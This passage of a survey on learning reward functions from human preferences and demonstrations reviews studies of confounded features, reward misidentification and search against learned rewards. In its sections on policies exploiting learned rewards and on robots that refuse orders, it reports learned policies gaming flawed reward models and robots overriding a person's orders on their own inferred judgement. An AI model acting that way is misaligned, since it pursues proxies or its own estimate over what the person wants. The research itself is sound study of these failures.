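If all defaults are zero, the answers show which option in each pair is better, because attention cannot be negative. They don't show by how much, and a learner that wrongly assumes equal attention can still get the order wrong. Xing gives an example with three options, here called X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

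| Comparison | Reward difference | Attention | Log-odds | Picks the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| X with Z | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| Y with Z | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88.1% |

The majority is right about every pair. But with unlimited answers, split equally among the pairs, the Bradley–Terry model scores X at 0.98 and Y at 1.11, with Z fixed at zero. It wrongly ranks Y first because people notice so easily that Y is better than Z.

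Unlike the tie for a single pair, this error can be detected in the data. If one reward function explained all the answers, the log-odds for X over Z would be 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, but here they are 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Inconsistencies of this kind made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. In simulations where votes followed a single reward function, they made up 2.5% on average and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of runs.

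The result is weaker evidence about attention than about the Bradley–Terry model. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and pooling them can produce inconsistencies by itself. The effect was also not statistically significant when ties counted as half a win for each side, and it was small, with the best-fitting scores losing only about 0.003 bits per vote.

### Information from outside the answers

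The remedy depends on which quantity is unknown. If the default comes from the order of presentation, a designer can swap the order. Suppose the person picks the low path 73.1% of the time when she sees it first and 50% when she sees it second. The log-odds are 1 and 0, so the order adds 0.5 when the low path comes first and subtracts 0.5 when it comes second. The remaining 0.5 is attention times reward difference. Swapping doesn't remove a default that stays with the option, like the heavy arm or an answer's confident tone.

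To separate attention from reward, a learner needs a measurement of how the person reached her answer. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. A single answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

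These people could see everything relevant, but someone who overlooks an error in a fluent answer may decide quickly, which would make the choice look easy. A more direct test is to help her look, for example by pointing out claims to check, and see whether her answers change. Relying on more answers alone is slow when attention is low, as it was with a small β.

### Raters of unknown reliability

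When several people compare options, a learner may try to estimate how far to trust each person. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, multiply the reward difference by a trust weight for each rater. The weight is positive for a reliable rater, zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who consistently gives the wrong answer. The learner can reverse the answers of a rater with a negative weight.

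Suppose three raters choose the low path 73.1% of the time and a fourth chooses it 26.9% of the time. The low path may be one unit better, with trust weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1, or one unit worse, with weights of −1, −1, −1 and 1. Each rater's log-odds are the product of the weight and the reward difference, so reversing the signs of both leaves the log-odds unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the comparisons connect all the behaviours and the raters overlap enough, the only ambiguities left are this reversal and two unimportant ones, an added constant and a change of scale.

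One rater whom the designer knows to be reliable would break the tie, but Hosseini and colleagues rely on most raters being reliable. Their method starts with equal trust in every rater and a reward of zero for everything, so the first update follows the majority and later updates reinforce that direction. In simulations, it found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who always favored the wrong direction, but in none of the runs with one reliable rater and three who favored the wrong direction. Even with the reliable majority, a version that started from large random rewards succeeded in only 36% of runs.

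The majority rule is therefore an assumption about the raters that their answers cannot confirm. A negative weight may also belong to a rater who wants something different. In most of the simulations, each rater judged different pairs, so the theorem did not apply and the learner had to connect the raters through its shared reward model.

### Noise of unknown size

Some reward models for language models predict both how good an answer is and how much people's judgements of it vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a version in which the value people assign to each answer follows a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that a person prefers the first answer is then

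Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every r. Neither change alters which answer has the highest mean, so this tie is less dangerous than a reversed reward, but it makes the estimated noise hard to interpret.

Fang and colleagues prove that two additional yes-or-no judgements of individual answers are enough to determine both r and s: whether the answer exceeds a low standard, and whether it exceeds a high one. For example, suppose the standards are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds the low one 84.1% of the time and the high one 69.1% of the time. On a bell curve, these probabilities place the standards 1 and 0.5 standard deviations below the mean. The standards are one unit apart, so half a standard deviation is one unit and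 s is 2. The mean, r, is one standard deviation above 0, so it is also 2.

The proof requires the probabilities of these judgements under the same distribution that governs the comparisons. In practice, Fang and colleagues took their labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. These labels fix the scale but can introduce those models' errors.

### Which errors a learner can tolerate

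The ties above leave open how wrong a model of the person can be before the learner goes badly astray. Skalse and Abate give a precise definition for learning from demonstrations. Let f be the planner that the learner assumes and g the person's real planner. The learner finds some reward function that would produce her behaviour under f. The assumed planner is ε-robust to the real one if this always brings the learner within ε of the truth:

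if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

Here R₂ is the true reward function, R₁ is the learned one and d is the distance between them. The definition also requires that the learner would come within ε of the true reward function if f were correct, that the person never behaves in a way f rules out, and that f and g differ.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by removing potential shaping and redistribution over successor states, scaling each function to length 1, and halving the ordinary distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

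| Error in the learner's model | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong value of β in the Boltzmann model | Tolerated for every ε, however wrong the value |
| The person behaves as the Boltzmann model predicts for a reward function within ε of her own | Tolerated |
| Discount factor wrong by any amount | Not tolerated for any ε below 0.5 |
| Odds of outcomes wrong by any amount | Not tolerated for any ε below 0.5 |
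| Arbitrary small changes in the action probabilities | Not tolerated for any ε below 1 |

A wrong β is harmless only if the real β is the same for every choice. When it varies, as attention does in Xing's example, the learner can learn the wrong ranking. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour does worst under this definition. Once ε is small enough, it fails if the person uses any other planner, because many reward functions with different rankings share the same optimal policy.

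The example with two paths shows why a small error in the discount factor matters. The person discounts at 0.9, so her choices imply that x + 0.9y = 4, where x and y are the reward differences between the paths at the first and second steps. A learner that assumes 0.89 solves x + 0.89y = 4 instead. One solution is x = 894 and y = −1000. Under the correct discount factor, this reward function makes the path she prefers worse than the other by 6.

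A robot that also plans with a discount factor of 0.89 would still take the path she wants, because its two errors cancel out. The failure also requires enormous rewards. If they lie between −10 and 10, y is at most 20 in absolute value, and an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the gap of 4 by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is still among them.

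A small change in the action probabilities can reverse the inferred preference when the person is nearly indifferent. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.01 between two options, she picks the better one 50.25% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point is enough. Acting on the reversed preference loses little reward on that choice. But the distance between reward functions doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so the reversal still gives the largest possible distance. Requiring reward functions of a fixed size doesn't help, since nearly all of that size can come from potential shaping.

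The Boltzmann model does much better if the learner only has to identify the best action in each state. The model treats more frequent actions as better, so the learner succeeds whenever the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. This includes someone who errs one time in ten regardless of the stakes. The model fails even this easier test for the person with the heavy arm.

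### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a joystick, a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed planner, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as assumed in every state and under every reward function. Yet when the learner infers the reward from this person's demonstrations, the squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

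The construction changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. One example multiplies the probability density in those intervals by a billion, but only if the person's reward parameter is below 0.001. If the intervals are narrow enough, the overall change in behaviour is negligible. The observed actions are then evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, but the learner, using its own model, can infer a very different value. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, since their unusual behaviour would have to occur exactly around the recorded actions.

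Their main result is more encouraging. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, bowl-shaped function of the reward parameters, turned upside down, with curvature of at least c. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

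The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed behaviour from the real behaviour, averaged over the states the person visits. A better model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error.

This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, especially since Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor. The results differ mostly because the learners consider different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best. If some change to the parameters leaves behaviour the same, as potential shaping does, then c is zero and the bound no longer limits anything. The bound for the discount factor can also be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 in size, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of 9 nats, while even a model that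 predicts uniformly random choices has a divergence of at most 1.6 nats.

In the experiments, the learner had to estimate one number. In three small grid worlds, it was the reward for reaching a goal. The simulated person weighed this reward against a closer stopping point and the danger of lava, but she either underestimated how often she would slip or cared too little about later rewards. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the number was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilot either misjudged the engine's power or was still learning to fly. In each case, when the person's behaviour differed only slightly from what the learner's model predicted, the error in the estimated reward was also small.

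Ten people also played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players' pooled flights, then varied the learner's model of the pilot from near-optimal play to the imitation itself. The learner's error in the landing position fell as the model came closer to the imitation. This is good evidence that ordinary human mistakes need not have catastrophic effects. But the "better" models were made by mixing in the correct one, which a designer working on a real task wouldn't have. The game also had only one unknown number, which leaves no room for confounded features or shaped rewards.

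### Wrong beliefs about the person's options

In the expensive peanuts example, the learner was wrong about which options the shopper had noticed. Freedman and colleagues classify such mistakes by how the learner's list of options compares with the person's, and by whether the best option across both lists was available to the person. They leave out cases in which the person chooses something that is not on the learner's list, because the learner would immediately detect that its list was wrong.

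Their simulated robot crossed a 20-by-20 grid from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner, with up to 35 steps and patches of lava on the way. It was given the value of the goal but had to learn the weights on lava and on each step. The true weights were among its candidates, and the simulated person always gave the best demonstration on her own list.

| Learner's list compared with hers | Was the best option available to her? | Usual effect on the learner's confidence | Mean regret |
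|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks some of her options | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Has extra options | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Overlaps partly | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| Has extra options | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| Overlaps partly | No | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

Errors do little harm as long as the person could give the best demonstration. The average in the bottom row is so high because her choice could be the worst one on the learner's list. In one case, both of her routes were long and crossed lava, and she chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list contained shorter routes with less lava, so the learner concluded that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible. With the other types of error, the learner's list always contains an option no better than her choice, which prevents such a complete reversal.

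The values 0.04 and −0.04 differ only in sign because swapping the two lists turns one type of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is zero if each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse and the person would make the same choice from either list. Real designers probably don't make both types of error equally often, since it is easier to overlook a person's limits than to invent new ones.

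Freedman and colleagues suggest that, when in doubt, the learner should be given a long list of options the person may have considered, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. A long list can still cause harm, as their most realistic test shows. In this test, on a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". The learner's list also included a route that avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal. The learner inferred that the person had considered and rejected that route, and its regret was 0.67. It could have avoided this by asking whether the person had considered that route.

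## Simulations in which the features are confounded

The theorems show that feedback can fit a bad reward function as well as the true one, but they don't show whether an ordinary learning algorithm will pick the bad one. Researchers can test this in simulation, where they know the true reward function.

### How a simulation test works

A typical test has six steps:

1. Choose a reward function and hide it from the learner.
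2. Generate trajectories of varying quality and, for each pair, label the one with the higher true reward as preferred.
3. Fit a reward model to most of these labels.
4. Check how many of the remaining comparisons the model predicts correctly.
5. Train a policy to maximise the learned reward.
6. Score that policy with the true reward function.

A researcher who stopped at step 4 would miss most of the failures below, because the held-back comparisons have the same gaps in coverage as the training data. In step 5, the policy can move to behaviour that the data never included, and the researcher needs the true reward function in step 6 to tell whether that behaviour is good.

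In a simulation, a researcher can test whether a misleading feature is making the policy worse by removing it, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the policy improves. But simulations are poor evidence of how often real feedback is confounded, because the researcher decides how strong the confounding is.

### High accuracy and failed policies

*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed early study of this kind, and it uses three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot repeatedly scratches a spot on a person's arm.

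For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, which gave trajectories of very different quality. The largest data set contained comparisons of all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 trajectories. The labels contained no mistakes, and the reward model was a small neural network whose inputs included every feature that affected the true reward. The results are averages over three random seeds.

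| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of the policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If the trajectories were spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, about 84% of the pairs compared two different levels. A reward model could get most of those pairs right from any sign of general competence, whether or not the true reward depended on that sign.

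Training on 67 times as many comparisons raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7%, with 780 comparisons, to 60.3%. In Itch Scratching, the success rate rose only from 0 to 1.3%. In Reacher, it rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

The last two rows of the table rule out poor policy training as the cause of the failures. If the learned reward had been right and training had failed to maximise it, the policy trained on the true reward would have scored higher on the learned reward too. In all three tasks it scored lower, so better policy training would not have fixed the problem. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward predicts preferences well but favours bad behaviour over good.

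The same check had a different result for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With the largest data set, the learned reward was 191 for the policy trained on it and 816 for the policy trained on the true reward. The reward model scored the better runner higher, so the failure was in the policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute the difference to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input.

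### How the errors arose

In Feeding, the true reward falls as the distance between the spoon and the mouth grows. The reward model received the difference between their positions along each axis. Let y be this difference along the axis that runs into the person's face, with y = 0 at the mouth and y negative in front of it. Along this axis alone, the true reward is −|y|. While the spoon is in front of the face, −|y| equals y, so a learner cannot tell which of them is the true reward by comparing trajectories that stay there.

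The network learned something close to y. Tien and colleagues examined how the learned reward responded to each input and found that it kept rising as the spoon moved into, past and behind the head. Here the confounded features are both functions of the same relevant quantity, so deleting irrelevant inputs could not have fixed the error.

In Reacher, the data contained a slight correlation between high reward and high angular velocity, and the network gave velocity a small positive weight. The velocities in the data covered a limited range, so the weight hardly affected test accuracy. But a policy can make the arm spin very fast, and then even a small weight produces a large learned reward. The policy learned to spin the arm instead of reaching for the target.

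### Changing one factor at a time

Tien and colleagues also found that removing features that had no effect on the true reward generally improved the policies, though not in Feeding, where the main error involved a relevant feature. In an earlier version of their study, they gave a linear reward model a few hand-made features matching the true reward, and 2,000 comparisons of clearly different trajectories were enough for 99.7% success in Feeding and 90.7% in Itch Scratching. Adding the raw observations to these features made the results worse, although the learner then had strictly more information.

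For the other factors, the study used EPIC to measure the distance between the learned and true reward functions, ignoring potential shaping and positive scaling. This distance depends on the behaviour used to measure it, so the table gives it for both the behaviour in the training data and the behaviour that occurred during policy training. The numbers are comparable only within each pair of rows.

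| Reward model | Distance on the training data | Distance during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Labels without mistakes | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All relevant features visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network and the noisy labels both produced reward models that were closer to the true reward on the training data and farther from it in the states the policy visited. However, larger networks did not always lead to worse policies. In Feeding, with the largest data set, policies improved steadily as the network grew.

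The noisy labels in the table led to much worse policies than perfect labels did, even though fewer than 3% of them were wrong and the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high. This is surprising because the simulated person who gave them followed the Boltzmann choice model, exactly as the learner assumed, and in theory such a person reveals more about the reward than one who never errs. But the theory applies to unlimited data that cover every comparison, whereas a network with limited data can use irrelevant features to fit the mistakes. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, since noise and irrelevant features together did more damage than either alone.

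Hiding the food from the reward model in Feeding reduced success from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward without seeing the food succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the robot needed this information only to learn what the person wanted. Here, the distance on the training data was already large enough to serve as a warning.

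The same visible features gave 97.3% here but only 60.3% in the main experiment, so the failure in Feeding was not inevitable. The difference probably comes from a larger network, since the study reports identical figures in both cases for how far the policy moved from the training data.

The reward model for Itch Scratching was harder to repair. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact, and does not press too hard. The model received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch but did not learn to combine them, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant features. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that networks more readily learn simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory than a rule whose parts matter only in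 certain situations.

### A benchmark with deliberate confounding

The correlations in these tasks came from how the trajectories were generated. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) instead built confounding into six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. An agent that goes straight to the goal and stops there ends with calm water, so the learner may conclude that the person wants calm water. In the other three, the position of the goal or the colour of the object to fetch is misleading in 90% of the training cases, and the pattern is absent from the test.

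Their method, IMPEC, asks the person to place trajectories in a ranked list. The learner chooses the trajectory whose rank would provide the most information about the reward model, then finds its position by asking the person to compare it with trajectories already on the list. From that position, the learner can infer further preferences without asking, because a trajectory that beats the fifth on the list should also beat the sixth. In one task, a budget of 600 questions gave 791 distinct comparisons this way, against 594 for standard learning.

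| Task | Misleading feature | Return, standard learning | Return, IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Calm water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Place of the goal | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | Colour of the key | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
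| Go to Door | Place of the door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

With five runs per task, only the result for Lava-Position is strong evidence of an improvement. Standard learning's results vary widely because it finds the right goal in some runs and pursues the misleading one in others. In a further experiment with 25 runs of each method, standard learning failed in 6 and IMPEC in 2, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

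More data also helped here. Standard learning still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons, but with 1,500 its results varied as little as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues call this ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only the 150 comparisons IMPEC starts with. It is five times the 300 that IMPEC uses in total. More data can help in these tasks because the confounding is imperfect. An agent that stops in the wrong place also calms the water, and each such trajectory is evidence against the wrong reward function.

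### When the confounding is perfect

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) removed these exceptions. A simulated robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube is always the same colour during training, and the test swaps the colours. The table gives the accuracy of standard reward models trained on one task at a time, using either camera images or a list of measurements that includes each cube's size and colour.

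| Task | Measurements, same colours | Measurements, swapped | Images, same colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

A reward model that relied only on size would be unaffected by the swap, and one that relied only on colour would get nearly every comparison wrong. Both patterns appear in the table, even though size and colour fit the training data equally well in every task. Perfect confounding therefore does not always produce a bad reward model, but a designer who checked only the columns for unchanged colours could not have told which models were bad.

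Training one model on all four tasks helped, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. With images, accuracy after the swap rose from 16.7% to 53.3% in Pick and from 5.3% to 58.7% in Pull. This agrees with the theorems on combining feedback from different environments, although the improvement was partial.

Adding comparisons of the same kind helped much less. In a version with two tasks, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy in Pick from 57.3% to 69.3%, while accuracy in Place peaked at 82.0% with 1,000 comparisons.

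The remedy of Hwang and colleagues is to ask the person for a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the reward model represents each trajectory as a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ,

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

and a remainder. It trains φ∥ to explain the preference on its own and penalises any difference in reward between the two trajectories that comes from the remainder. With 2,000 comparisons per task, this gave 91.3% accuracy in Pick after the swap. With 1,000 comparisons it gave 82.0%, or 78.3% when only a quarter of them came with reasons. The reasons were always correct because a program supplied them. Real people may give vague reasons or mention only some of what influenced them.

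In another set of simulated tasks, the study also found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward model's accuracy outside its training conditions and the success of policies trained on it. This accuracy is therefore a useful check if the test separates the features that were confounded in training, but the designer first has to suspect which features those are.

### Searching harder against a learned reward

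A robot can also use a learned reward to choose among plans as it acts. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested a planner that starts from a policy copied from demonstrations. At each step, the planner generates 256 random variations of the policy's next 20 actions and scores them with the learned reward. It then averages these plans, giving more weight to those with better scores, and executes the first action of the result. A temperature setting determines how strongly the planner favours the top plans.

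In one task, a robot arm has to open a drawer. The copied policy achieved a true return of 898, and the planner achieved 1,090 when it used the true reward. With a reward model trained on 500 simulated labels, the return was 707 under gentle search and 504 under hard search. The two researchers also labelled pairs themselves without seeing the true returns. A reward model trained on 300 of these labels was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons, but under hard search the return was 216 and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

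A bound from the same paper explains why hard search is risky. Let σ be the standard deviation, over the proposed plans, of the learned reward's error, and let s measure how unevenly the planner weights them. Then

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σs

s is about 16 if the planner picks only the best-scoring of 256 plans, and about 1.7 if it gives equal weight to the best 64. When the scores follow a bell curve, the best-scoring plan is predicted to be about 2.8 standard deviations better than average, and the best 64 about 1.3 on average. Picking the single best plan therefore guarantees a true gain, even in the worst case, only if the learned and true returns have a correlation above 0.98 across the proposals. For the best 64, a correlation of 0.68 is enough.

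The reward model trained on 500 labels had 88% accuracy on held-out comparisons but a correlation of only 0.07 on the planner's proposals. The failure with human labels seems to come from 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by their true returns, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they left out the 55 close pairs. Small variations on one plan are also close to each other, so a reward model trained only on easy comparisons ranks them poorly.

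Hard search was not always harmful. It did better than the copied policy's noisy variations in a window-opening task, and with 2,000 labels it became safe in the drawer task, though not in a plate-sliding task. Bakshi and Bose's results show that held-out accuracy can miss serious errors, but because they did not plant a misleading feature, the results do not show that confounding caused these errors.

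### Attempts at repair

Because the bad policies behave in ways the training data doesn't cover, Tien and colleagues tried penalising unfamiliar behaviour. They estimated how unfamiliar the policy's behaviour was and subtracted that estimate from the learned reward. The results got worse, apparently because the policy could exploit errors in the penalty too.

They also tried collecting new labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and updated both the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. Bakshi and Bose had better results when they used half of the 500 labels for the drawer on trajectories from the planner. The return under hard search rose from 504 to 834, and to 975 when the planner also penalised disagreement among five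 reward models.

The two experiments differ in how much the learner's behavior could change after it received new labels. The planner considers only variations on a copied policy, so a few hundred labels can cover much of what it might do next. A policy trained from scratch can find a new error after each correction. This may explain the different outcomes, but nobody has tested both methods on the same task, and Tien and colleagues call their experiment preliminary.

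Choosing questions by expected information did not reliably help either. In the grid worlds, a learner that chose pairs this way was often statistically indistinguishable from one that did not, and in the simplest world its average return was lower (7.3 against 12.9).

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) trace part of the difficulty to the learner's initial belief. They simulated a robot arm that first receives ten demonstrations from a teacher who neglects one or two relevant features. The demonstrations leave the learner with wrong weights on those features and on irrelevant ones, such as the distance to a banana. A standard active learner then uses its first questions to correct these errors.

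Their learner detects which features it learned poorly from the demonstrations and discards its conclusions about them. It also uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant and sets their weights close to zero. The trajectories it rated highest had on average 13.0% more true reward than the standard learner's after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. These trajectories came from a fixed set, so the test did not include a search for new behaviour that might exploit remaining errors.

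Merker and colleagues also told the simulated person to consider only the neglected features when answering. The learner quickly found out about those features, but its performance later declined when only one had been neglected. Answers based on a single feature don't show how much of it the person would give up for something else.

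## Simulations and robot trials in which a feature is missing

In most of the simulations above, the reward model received every feature that affected the true reward but relied on the wrong ones. Researchers can also withhold a feature, so that none of the candidates matches what the person wants. According to Berk's theorem, the learner then settles on the closest candidate. In the cup example, the learner became almost certain that the person cared about height. Experiments can measure how much such an error reduces the reward and whether the learner could have noticed it in time.

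### A robot that may refuse orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who gives a robot orders. In each round, she orders one of ten actions, each with ten features. She knows how much weight each feature deserves, but the robot has to infer the weights from her orders. The robot then takes the action that is best under its estimated weights, which may not be the one she ordered. The simulation draws the true weights from a standard normal distribution at the start of a run and draws new features for every action in every round.

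The person follows the Boltzmann choice model. Milli and colleagues also use the letter β, but theirs is a temperature. They divide the reward by it, so a high value means an unreliable person. Their setting of 2 corresponds to an inverse temperature of 0.5.

Obedience here means the probability that the robot does what the person ordered, and the robot's gain is its reward minus what it would have received by always obeying. If the robot has the right features and the person sometimes errs, the robot gets more reward by refusing some orders. In the long run, it follows an order only when no other action is better. When the person is less reliable, the robot can gain more by refusing, but her orders are also noisier evidence, so the gain takes longer to appear.

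Milli and colleagues then changed the robot's set of features. A robot with extra, irrelevant features still reached the highest possible reward, and along the way it was more obedient than a robot with the right features. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could get less reward than a robot that always obeyed.

A robot can give an irrelevant feature a weight of zero, so the true weights are still among its candidates and it eventually finds them. But if the robot lacks a relevant feature, no weights on the features it has can make up for the missing one.

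We can work out how large the gap must be before refusing orders does harm in this set-up. Suppose all ten weights have a size of 1 and the robot has learned as much from unlimited orders as its features allow.

| What the robot does | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Acts on all ten features | 4.87 |
| Acts on eight features | 4.35 |
| Acts on five features | 3.44 |
| Acts on three features | 2.67 |
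| Always obeys | 3.45 |

A robot with half the features does about as well as one that always obeys, and a robot with fewer does worse. These figures are for a robot that has finished learning, so one that acts on its estimate earlier will earn less. The set-up also limits the harm of missing a feature because the features vary independently, so a robot that ignores one gets an average amount of it. In a kitchen, a robot that considers only the cup's height might choose the path closest to the person.

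### Early disobedience as a warning

The effect on obedience has a geometric explanation. If a robot with only one feature chooses among ten randomly drawn actions, the best action must be the one with the most or the least of that feature. An order for any of the other eight then looks like a mistake. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is the best one under some set of weights. Extra features therefore give the robot more ways to make sense of an order.

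Milli and colleagues detect missing features by looking at how a robot responds to a person's first order. They prove that a robot using maximum likelihood follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one, provided the robot allows large enough weights. No other robot that acts on inferred weights is more obedient to the first order. If orders that no weights can explain should be rare, a robot that would often refuse a first order probably has the wrong features.

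A single order would be weak evidence, so the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its estimate. For each one, it fits the weights to that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If it disagrees with more than a small fraction of the ten, it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot earned more reward than the ordinary one when features were missing and did as well when none were.

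However, the test detects only large gaps. With ten actions, a robot that has nine of the ten features always passes, because some set of weights fits any ordering of the actions. This does little harm here, since nine features are enough for an average reward of 4.62. An undetected gap would matter more if the missing feature affected safety, such as the distance between hot coffee and someone's face.

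### Inferring β from demonstrations

Pushing or guiding a robot arm by hand gives it richer evidence than an order does. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for learning from pushes, and Bobu and colleagues extended it to demonstrations in 2020. In both cases, the robot infers β together with θ and treats a low β as a sign that its features cannot explain what the person did.

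The version for demonstrations has four steps:

1. List the combinations of θ and β. With three features (efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop), the researchers used 19 sets of weights, all of length 1, and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Every combination starts with the same probability.
2. Generate 1,500 alternative trajectories by running a motion planner on randomly chosen weights.
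3. For each combination, compare the demonstration ξ with the alternatives ξ′:

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ′))

4. Multiply the result by the prior, and rescale so that the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 1.

To see why this can reveal a missing feature, suppose that under some θ the rewards of the alternatives follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the demonstration's reward is r above the average, its log-probability exceeds that of a random choice by

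βr − β²/2

This is largest when β equals r, where it equals r²/2. A demonstration two standard deviations above average therefore favours a β of 2 over random behaviour by 2 nats, while one only 0.2 standard deviations above average favours a β of 0.2 by 0.02 nats. If the demonstration looks ordinary under every set of weights θ, the robot ends up with low values of β and nearly equal belief in all the sets.

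Bobu and colleagues produced this pattern with a computer-generated demonstration that kept the cup as far as possible from a person's body. The robot had no feature for that distance. They then asked 12 people to guide a real seven-joint robot arm from a cupboard shelf to a table.

| What the participants tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
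| Keep the cup away from their bodies | No | A low β for all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | A high β for avoiding the laptop from some demonstrations, a low β from others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, the right weights from all 12 together |

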